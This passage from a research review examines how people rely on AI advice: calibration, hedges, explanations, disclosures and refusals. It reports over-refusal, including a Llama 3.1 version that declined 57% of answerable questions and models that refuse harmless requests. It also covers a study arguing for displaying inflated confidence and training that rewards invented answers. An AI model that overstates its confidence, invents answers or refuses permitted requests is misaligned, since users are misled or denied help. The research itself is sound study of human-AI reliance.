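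Someone who took the observed failure rates at face value and cared only about the average payoff would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids were lower in all three cases, but they fell by only six cents rather than 20. Participants wrote their own prompts, so doubts about their prompting may have lowered even the highest bids. The small response resembles the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found. It probably also matters that, unlike in the forecasting studies, participants had no forecasts of their own to use instead and gave up the reward if they refused the tool.

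### Assistants that adapt to the user's trust

In the forecasting studies, participants made one choice that covered a whole series of answers. *Adjust for Trust* tracked how people's reliance changed from one answer to the next. Laypeople each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. For each problem, participants chose an answer, saw the assistant's recommendation and confidence, and chose again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The researchers tested whether that rating predicted what the person did on the next problem, counting only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the assistant's recommendation.

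Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses (misuse) when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the right diagnoses that contradicted their own (disuse) when their trust was low and 40% otherwise, so disuse was by far the more common error.

These figures are correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign people a level of trust. The researchers pooled answers from all participants, so a few habitual sceptics could account for most of the low-trust cases. Those sceptics might reject advice for reasons other than low trust, such as confidence in their own expertise.

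In the later experiments, which did assign people at random, the assistant added a short explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and a reason the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. At those moments, the supporting explanations reduced disuse by 13–31%, the counter-explanations reduced misuse by 10–23%, and both made final decisions more accurate. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

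Supporting explanations helped most when the assistant was overconfident, which was also when low trust was most common. That assistant was right only 64% of the time, so many of its explanations supported wrong answers. The explanations still did more good than harm, probably because people with low trust were rejecting so many right answers.

The content of the explanations may not account for the whole effect, since they came with a 15-second wait before the final decision. A ten-second pause alone, after the recommendation, reduced misuse among people with high trust. Among people with low trust, a ten-second message before the recommendation saying the AI was "thinking" did not help.

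A commercial assistant could not easily copy this design, because it relied on users rating their trust after every problem. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, their estimates were too poor to identify when trust was high or low. The design also relied on users finding out the right answer each time, as the betting game did.

### Use despite distrust

In ordinary use, people who lose trust in a system often keep using it. About half of the respondents in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported some loss of trust after encountering invented facts, but only two said they had cut back on language models as a supporting tool. Others went back to ordinary web searches for facts. "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less," one respondent wrote. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of programmers similarly found heavy daily use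 and very little unconditional trust.

Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither shows whether use rose or fell. The language model survey ran for about a month, from December 2024 to January 2025, and recruited people through a university, LinkedIn and e-mail. Its count of people who cut back comes from open comments, so others may have cut back without mentioning it. Five respondents had never used a language model, some of them because they distrusted it.

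People can use a system they distrust, or avoid one they trust, partly because they are choosing between it and an alternative. The student who turned to an AI system at 2 AM had low trust in it but no better option. In the forecasting study with the easy target, people trusted the model as much as anyone else did but avoided it because they felt able to do the job themselves.

People can also keep using a system while relying on it for less. Some respondents to the language model survey trusted answers less when more was at stake. One trusted the answers completely when a mistake would not matter and 70–80% when the answer had to be right. Another relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important and complex ones. A record of how often such people open the app would not show whether they had stopped asking it serious questions.

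A third explanation is that people may keep using a system they don't trust if its answers are quick to check. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. Asking an AI system and checking its answer takes five minutes, the check catches every error, and a wrong answer means doing the task by hand. If the user expects the system to be right 90% of the time, using it takes an average of 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 minutes. If that expectation falls to 50%, the average rises to 20 minutes, which is still less than 30, so the user has reason to keep using the system. The user would give up only if the expectation fell below about 17%. If asking and checking takes 25 minutes instead, that threshold rises to about 83%, and the same fall from 90% to 50% would end use. Programmers can often test code quickly, which may be why so many of them use tools they don't trust.

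The calculation assumes that people check the output. In the language model survey, 38% said they always verified it, 51% selectively and 11% never. Some who claimed to verify everything also admitted to accepting the model's summaries uncritically. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work because they had relied on it too much.

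## What happens when users do not notice the overconfidence

Players in the betting game saw every confident error. Users who don't find out about the errors can keep trusting an overconfident system while acting on more of its wrong answers.

### City photographs with and without feedback

Li and colleagues tested both situations with their city photographs, in two experiments with 126 people each. People working alone got 65% of the photographs right, and the AI got 70%. In each experiment, 42 people used the underconfident version of the AI (60% confidence on average), 42 used the calibrated one (70%) and 42 used the overconfident one (80%). The confidence score for a single photograph could differ from the version's average by up to 15 points.

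Participants practised on 10 photographs, answered questions about the AI, and then worked through 30 more. The results on behaviour come from those 30. In the first experiment, participants never learned which answers were right, so they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them.

The second experiment added two kinds of help during practice. Participants read a page stating whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback after each of the ten practice photographs, and at the end they saw how accurate the AI and their own final answers had been. The last 30 photographs again came without feedback.

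| Help during practice | AI's average confidence | Trust in its answers (1–7) | Misuse | Disuse | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5.0 | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| None | 70% | 5.2 | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| None | 80% | 5.2 | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Disclosure and feedback | 60% | 4.4 | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| Disclosure and feedback | 70% | 5.0 | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Disclosure and feedback | 80% | 4.4 | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

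Misuse here is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and disuse is how often they did not switch when it was right. The accuracy gain is the difference in accuracy between participants' first and final answers.

Without help, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought its confidence was about right. The group trusted the AI's answers as much as the people with the calibrated AI did, but switched to wrong answers more often (41% compared with 28%) and gained less accuracy from the AI (7.2 points compared with 11.9). Participants rated their trust before the 30 main photographs, so the ratings don't measure whether trust changed during the main task. But they learned nothing new about the AI's accuracy during that task, so they had little reason to revise their opinion.

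Underconfidence was about as hard to recognise as overconfidence (29% of people recognised it) and about as harmful. It cut the gain to 6.5 points because people rejected more correct answers.

The disuse rates look high, apparently because they include photographs on which the participant had already chosen the AI's answer. If so, and if people changed their answers only to follow the AI, the rates imply that the calibrated AI led the average person to correct 5.7 mistakes and change 2.1 right answers to wrong ones over the 30 photographs. The overconfident AI led to almost as many corrections (5.6) but also to 3.5 new mistakes. The underconfident AI led to only 1.5 new mistakes, but also to just 3.5 corrections. Each photograph counted the same, so users' extra false acceptances with the overconfident AI and extra false rejections with the underconfident AI lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

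### What disclosure changed

With disclosure and feedback, 74% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and their trust in its answers was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment. Users of the calibrated AI also saw it get three in ten answers wrong, but their trust hardly differed between the experiments (5.0 and 5.2). So seeing errors alone did not lower trust much, but trust was lower when people also learned that the AI's confidence did not match its accuracy.

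The lower trust did little to improve accuracy. When their first answer differed from the overconfident AI's, people switched to the AI's answer 46% of the time, compared with 70% in the first experiment. They changed about 1.7 right answers to wrong ones instead of 3.5, but they also corrected only 4.1 mistakes instead of 5.6. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 points without help.

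People had good reason to discount the AI's confidence scores, but they also came to doubt its answers, which were still right 70% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules and see overconfidence as arrogance. The wording of the disclosure may also have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as this AI's actual gap.

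The 74% is weak evidence that feedback by itself exposes overconfidence, because participants had already read the answer on the page. Ten photographs could hardly have revealed it, since an AI that was right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. Li and Steyvers' participants did learn to discount inflated scores without being told, but they had feedback on 50 trials, and the AI's overconfidence was much more extreme.

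### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

An average can hide how people respond to individual answers. Fregosi and colleagues varied the AI's confidence from one answer to the next for each of their 184 participants. The participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, they saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles, and every suggestion had a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the suggestion (high for a right one, low for a wrong one), on seven it was reversed (low for a right one, high for a wrong one), and on five it was medium. Nobody told the participants how often the labels matched.

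Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the confidence label fitted the suggestion and by 2 points where it did not. Accuracy fell when a wrong suggestion carried a high-confidence label.

The researchers also compared how often people gave up a right first answer for a wrong suggestion with how often they kept it, using a ratio of odds in which 1 means both happened equally often. The ratio was 0.14 when the wrong suggestion had a low confidence label and 0.46 when it had a high one. People usually kept a right answer in both cases, but much less reliably when the label was high. A similar ratio, for keeping a wrong answer instead of accepting a right suggestion, was 5.96 when the label was low and 0.53 when it was high.

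Low confidence on right answers may seem the greater danger in those figures partly because the puzzles were hard. In a pilot study, people working alone got only about 26% right. Most participants therefore had a wrong answer that good advice could have corrected, rather than a right one that a confident AI error could have led them to abandon. Confident errors would do more harm to experts who were usually right.

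This study did not measure trust directly, but participants rated how useful each suggestion was on a four-point scale. Suggestions with fitting labels scored 2.21 and those with misleading labels 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed the mismatch. If so, it had only a small effect on their ratings. The gap between high and low labels was five times as large (2.48 compared with 1.87). Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could account for some of these results.

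### An AI chosen to be wrong

A confident AI may make people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Only some could consult an AI system.

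In one of the experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. When no money was at stake, the share of right answers, pooled across experiments, was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100, averaging 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

The researchers deliberately asked about details that online text rarely mentions and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. After the first experiment, they replaced the live model with its recorded wrong answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the same questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's vehicle. The 9.2% therefore shows how accurate people are when a plausible but wrong answer is available, not how accurate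 they are with AI in general.

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the wrong advice must have replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. The marking may have exaggerated the drop, however, because it was lenient on vague answers. Green, brown and blue all counted as right for the colour of a turtle. "A car" counted for the vehicle, so someone guessing alone could score with that answer, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" presumably could not.

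Financial incentives changed behaviour somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the first of these experiments, participants with the incentives consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.4 without them, and got 17% right instead of 10%. They still declined to answer only 2% of the time. At those rates, the average person with the AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, while a person without it, who got 33% right and declined 21%, would lose about 8 cents.

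Reminding people of the payment rule before every question raised the share who declined, but only to 8%, compared with 41% without the AI. People also declined less often when the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, at 1% of the time compared with 35% without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was bad. But participants did not know that the AI was unreliable, and someone used to good answers from other AI systems could reasonably have expected good answers here too. The experiments show that people failed to notice the errors and grew more confident, but not that they were careless. The researchers also did not test whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the AI were usually right.

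### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from offloading, which means giving a specific task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator, while keeping control of the reasoning.

Their three experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants answered seven such problems, and some participants had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short justification.

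In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. The 238 people with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. They opened it on only about half of the problems. When they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time and its right ones 93% of the time.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer. If they had noticed the errors, their confidence would probably have fallen as the errors accumulated.

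These results show that people's accuracy depended heavily on the chatbot's. It is harder to tell whether people stopped thinking, because someone who considered an answer carefully and was persuaded by the justification would produce the same data as someone who copied it at a glance. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system can be reasonable when it is better than the user.

Their third experiment suggests that many people could have caught more errors. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% compared with 88%).

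This is a better outcome than in the photograph experiments, where disclosure led people to reject right and wrong answers alike. People can't tell from a general warning about an AI which of its answers to doubt, but payment and feedback on each problem give them a reason to examine every answer. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Even with both, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

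### Explanations that persuade

An explanation might help users notice a mistake, because a wrong answer should have a flaw somewhere in its reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

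Five groups of 25 people saw the same kind of answer. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations written after the answer. One group's explanations argued only that the answer was right, and the other's gave arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
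|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding arguments for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4 points. When people saw arguments both for and against the answer, they accepted wrong answers least often, and still accepted right answers more often than when they saw the answer alone.

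Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own figures don't fully support this. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by smaller amounts. The reasoning trace did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, but it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided explanation did. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations look promising for users who most need to avoid accepting wrong answers, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

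Some evidence suggests that a convincing explanation can make people less cautious about accepting an AI's answer. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Finding a trace unhelpful apparently made participants more sceptical, which helped because most of the answers in those cases were wrong.

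A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions using replies from a fictional language model. They varied whether the reply was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong replies. They also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake.

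### What noticing requires

Feedback is the most direct way for users to discover errors, and it turned people against the consistently wrong model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is consistent with this, although its participants also had money at stake.

Feedback helps less if it comes late or if several decisions contributed to the result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command one side in a simulated naval battle. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, they divided their aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for attack, and another how many to use for defence. Participants saw a running score, but the final result reflected all their decisions. After a bad result, they often failed to identify which decisions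 had caused it. They tended to blame one of the two advisers and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. The sample was small and included only people who played video games, but the difficulty is general. A patient whose condition worsens weeks after following a chatbot's advice may not know whether the advice was to blame, and may lose trust in the wrong source.

**Knowledge of the subject** lets a user notice an error before acting on it. In the exam-problem experiment, participants rated how well they knew each problem before seeing the AI's answer. Among those who saw the answer without an explanation, people who said they knew the solution judged the AI correctly 80% of the time. People who said they could not solve the problem did so 47% of the time, about chance, as did those who thought they might solve it with more time. So the people who most needed the AI's help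 were the least able to notice its mistakes. These subgroups are small and based on self-ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow them. The photograph experiments showed that trust can stay high because errors go unnoticed. The link between trust and following wrong answers suggests that high trust may also make errors harder to notice, although it is only a correlation.

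An easy check can partly make up for a user's lack of feedback and knowledge. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, though less than explanations did. A user who opens a relevant source can settle the question without being an expert. Contradictions within an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, since a reader can notice that two statements conflict without knowing which is false. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction.

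Users can miss even easily caught errors because a confident answer gives them little reason to check it. The bat-and-ball problem takes a few seconds to verify. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, not $1.10. Yet people followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers to problems of this type. Jake Moffatt relied on the airline chatbot's reply even though it included a link to the airline's actual policy. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on the links to sources.

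## How users respond to expressed doubt and refusals

An AI system that is unsure can hedge, which means answering but expressing doubt, or it can abstain, which means declining to answer. Hedging can prompt users to check the answer. Either choice avoids some confident errors, but users may reject correct answers that are hedged and may dislike a system that abstains.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

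In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants could use any resources they liked to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, choosing four right answers and four wrong ones.

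The first group saw the answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
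|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 3.95 | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 3.66 | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 3.80 | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | – | 74% | – |

Compared with the group that saw no hedges, people who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in it and were less willing to use it, but their accuracy was 9 points higher. All four differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement, confidence in the AI and accuracy, and none of these were significant. People's confidence in their own final answers hardly differed between groups.

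First-person and impersonal hedges may have worked differently because people explained the AI's doubt differently. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question.

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still improved accuracy because people did better without this AI, and almost anything that made them rely on it less would have helped. Much of the benefit may not have come from the hedged answers. Within the first-person group, people were right 76% of the time when the AI hedged and 74% when it did not, a difference that was not significant. Doubt about some answers apparently made people more careful with the rest. When an unhedged answer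 was wrong, this group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges.

In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 95% to 83% when it was right. If these figures are taken at face value and every mistake counts the same, a first-person hedge helps more than it hurts only if at least 26% of the answers that carry it are wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. A system that is right 90% of the time would therefore do more harm than good by hedging at random, but it could still benefit from hedging only answers that are often wrong.

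Wrong AI answers made people less accurate even when the answers were hedged. People who saw a wrong answer with a first-person hedge got 52% of those questions right, while people with no AI got 65% of the same kind of question right.

### Warnings, highlighting and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other ways of making people more cautious. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw plain advice, and the other three saw one of these versions:

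- **A disclaimer:** every answer ended with the same reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red or pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote.
- **An implicit answer:** the advice gave the argument or the calculation but left the user to work out the final answer.

The results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, were as follows.

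| Advice | Misuse (followed unhelpful advice) | Disuse (rejected helpful advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% |
| With an implicit answer | 37% | 42% |

The disclaimer, highlighting and implicit answers all reduced misuse, although the disclaimer's effect was borderline significant. Highlighting and implicit answers seem to have reduced it by making people rely less on all advice, good and bad, but the rise in disuse was not significant for either. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of helpful to harmful reliance, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

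Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so that one success, at its level of significance, could easily be due to chance. It also did not recur with the jars, where none of the three interventions improved the ratio. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, implicit answers cut misuse there from 85% to 57% but raised disuse from 9% to 33%. Some people may have decided that the remaining arithmetic was not worth the effort.

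The disclaimer is like the sentence of caution that Wu, the sesame farmer, wished for, but Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a warning that follows every answer. Highlighting distinguishes between parts of an answer, but a model can give a word a low probability even when the fact is not in doubt, because several other words would do equally well.

People also rated the advice as less helpful in all three versions with extra caution, and those who saw highlighting thought it less accurate too. The extra caution did not make people better judges of their own decisions either. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

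Expressed doubt can either increase or reduce people's own checking. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the same group's answers without one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people searched and checked links less when an AI showed its uncertainty about individual relations within an answer, and relied more on the AI and its uncertainty cues.

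### The case for exaggerated confidence

If people reject too much good advice, making an AI seem more confident than it should be might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four kinds of two-choice question. Participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, or a person's income level from census data. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale between the two options, saw the advice as a mark on the same scale, and could then move the pointer again.

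The "AI" was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, and the researchers told participants how accurate it was. People changed their response after only about half of the advice. From these data, the researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move the pointer and another to predict how far. They then used both to find the distortion of the AI's confidence that should lead to the best final answers. For the option that the AI recommends, the formula amounts to:

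displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × *L* + β))

Here *L* is the log-odds of the original confidence, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, one of 90% becomes 96%, and no adjusted confidence is below 73%. The adjustment changes only the apparent certainty of the recommended answer, not the answer itself.

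Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the distorted confidence. The distorted version improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. When they repeated the test in Britain, the distorted version raised accuracy by 8.5 points more than the original for the paintings and 1.7 points more for the cities. With both countries combined, the improvement was significant (p = 0.009).

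This seems to contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one. The results probably differ because the AIs differed in how much better they were than their users. Li and colleagues' AI was only slightly more accurate than people working alone, so following it more often helped little. In the final tests by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while earlier participants were right 64% of the time on their own. People with such good advice lose more by rejecting it than by following its occasional mistakes. The improvement was indeed larger for paintings and cities than for sarcasm and income, where the advice was less accurate. Experts who are usually right without advice might gain nothing from an AI's exaggerated confidence, but the researchers did not test experts.

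The main objection to this case is that the study did not follow users over time. Participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they could not discover that the confidence was inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated people's behaviour as fixed, although real users may adapt. Li and Steyvers' participants, who had feedback, learned to discount inflated scores. If users of exaggerated advice did the same, the benefit would shrink, and even an accurate confidence score of 90% might no longer persuade them. Vodrahalli and colleagues also accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

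### Trust after a hedged error

Hedging might also protect trust, because a user who has been warned has less reason to feel let down. Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) expected this to matter a lot. One of the eight, imagining a confident answer that turned out to be wrong, said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

The same paper's experiment, with 5,151 Americans, found a much weaker effect. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, which was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a hedge. They rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

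Among people who saw a confidence sign, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The level of confidence shown made far less difference. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. Some of that gap may exist because trust started higher for confident answers and so had more room to fall.

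The betting game at ETH Zürich could not separate the harm of being wrong from the harm of being overconfident. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, being wrong caused most of the harm. But participants saw only one answer and had nothing at stake, so the researchers could not test whether repeated confident errors do more harm than repeated hedged ones.

### Choosing between a falsehood and an admission

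Many people would say they prefer an honest "I don't know" to a false answer. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested this by asking 300 people to pick one ChatGPT reply from each of five pairs.

Half of the participants chose between two versions of the same reply, one unmarked and one with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. The rest chose between a false answer about a recent event and a reply saying that ChatGPT might not know. Their instructions stated that one reply was false.

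Each choice came in two forms. In the second, participants also had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen reply was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong.

| Alternatives | Later task | Less truthful option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked or marked reply | None | 60% |
| Unmarked or marked reply | Judge a sentence | 51% |
| False answer or admission | None | 70% |
| False answer or admission | Judge a sentence | 68% |

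Participants may have preferred unmarked replies for their appearance, since they described them as neater. This preference disappeared when the marks became useful for the next task. The paper's statistics also overstate the evidence for the preference, because the test treated each person's five choices as if they came from five different people.

The preference for false answers is harder to explain away, because most participants seem to have known what they were choosing. When participants in the last experiment chose a false answer, they then judged a sentence from it correctly 85% of the time. Yet when asked directly, participants in that experiment agreed that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information (an average of 4.8 out of 5) and disagreed that it should provide information even if it is incorrect (1.25). Some also commented that an admission of ignorance increased their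 trust.

People said they valued honest doubt but usually did not choose it. However, participants had not asked the questions themselves and did not have to act on the answers, so the most a false but complete reply could cause them was a short wait. A farmer deciding what to spray would have a much stronger reason to prefer an admission of doubt.

These choices could still affect how AI systems behave, because developers often train language models on people's preferences between pairs of replies. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues warn that such training may encourage models to invent answers.

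### Refusals in a series of answers

Real users usually don't know which answers are false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation by mixing right answers, wrong answers and refusals without labelling them. Each of the 599 participants saw replies to 18 general questions. One group saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones. The other groups saw two or four refusals, which replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Some refusals included a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information.

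People liked refusals least. The differences reported in the paper imply average satisfaction of roughly 3.8 out of 5 for right answers, 3.0 for wrong answers and 1.4 for refusals. Nahar and colleagues note that participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, and conclude that satisfaction depends on more than accuracy. But the wrong answers still scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, so many participants probably believed them. Their satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for false answers than the choices in the ChatGPT study are.

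Giving a reason for refusals made them more acceptable only when they were rare. When there were two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.2 to 1.9. When there were four, the increase from 1.2 to 1.4 was not significant.

Dislike of individual refusals did not extend to the system as a whole. At the end, participants rated the AI on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy and useful and whether they intended to use it in future. The average rating did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.70). The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse than other participants at telling right answers from wrong ones.

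When an AI refused to answer some questions, participants did not rate its remaining answers as any more accurate. They were right not to in this experiment, since half of those answers were wrong in every group. If a system's refusals did make its remaining answers more accurate, users who learned whether those answers were correct might come to recognise the improvement.

Real systems can also refuse far more often than this. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1, an older language model, had the lowest rate of invented answers but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. A user facing that many false rejections might well give up on the system, but a short session with two or four refusals cannot show when.

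Partial answers may be a better alternative to refusing. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied models that refuse potentially harmful requests even when the user means no harm. Among 480 participants, a reply with general information but no actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Whether users had a harmless reason for asking made almost no difference. A system that doesn't know the full answer could likewise give the parts it is sure of, but the study did not test refusals due to a lack of knowledge.

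None of these experiments compares wrong answers with refusals at matched rates. Nahar and colleagues came closest, but their refusals replaced right answers as often as wrong ones, and participants did not learn during the session which answers were wrong. A direct comparison would need two systems that give the same right answers to 80 of 100 questions. One system would answer the remaining 20 wrongly, and the other would decline to answer them. Users would have to discover at least some of the errors, and researchers would have to record which system the users trusted and went back to.

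## The argument that a false acceptance costs more than a false rejection

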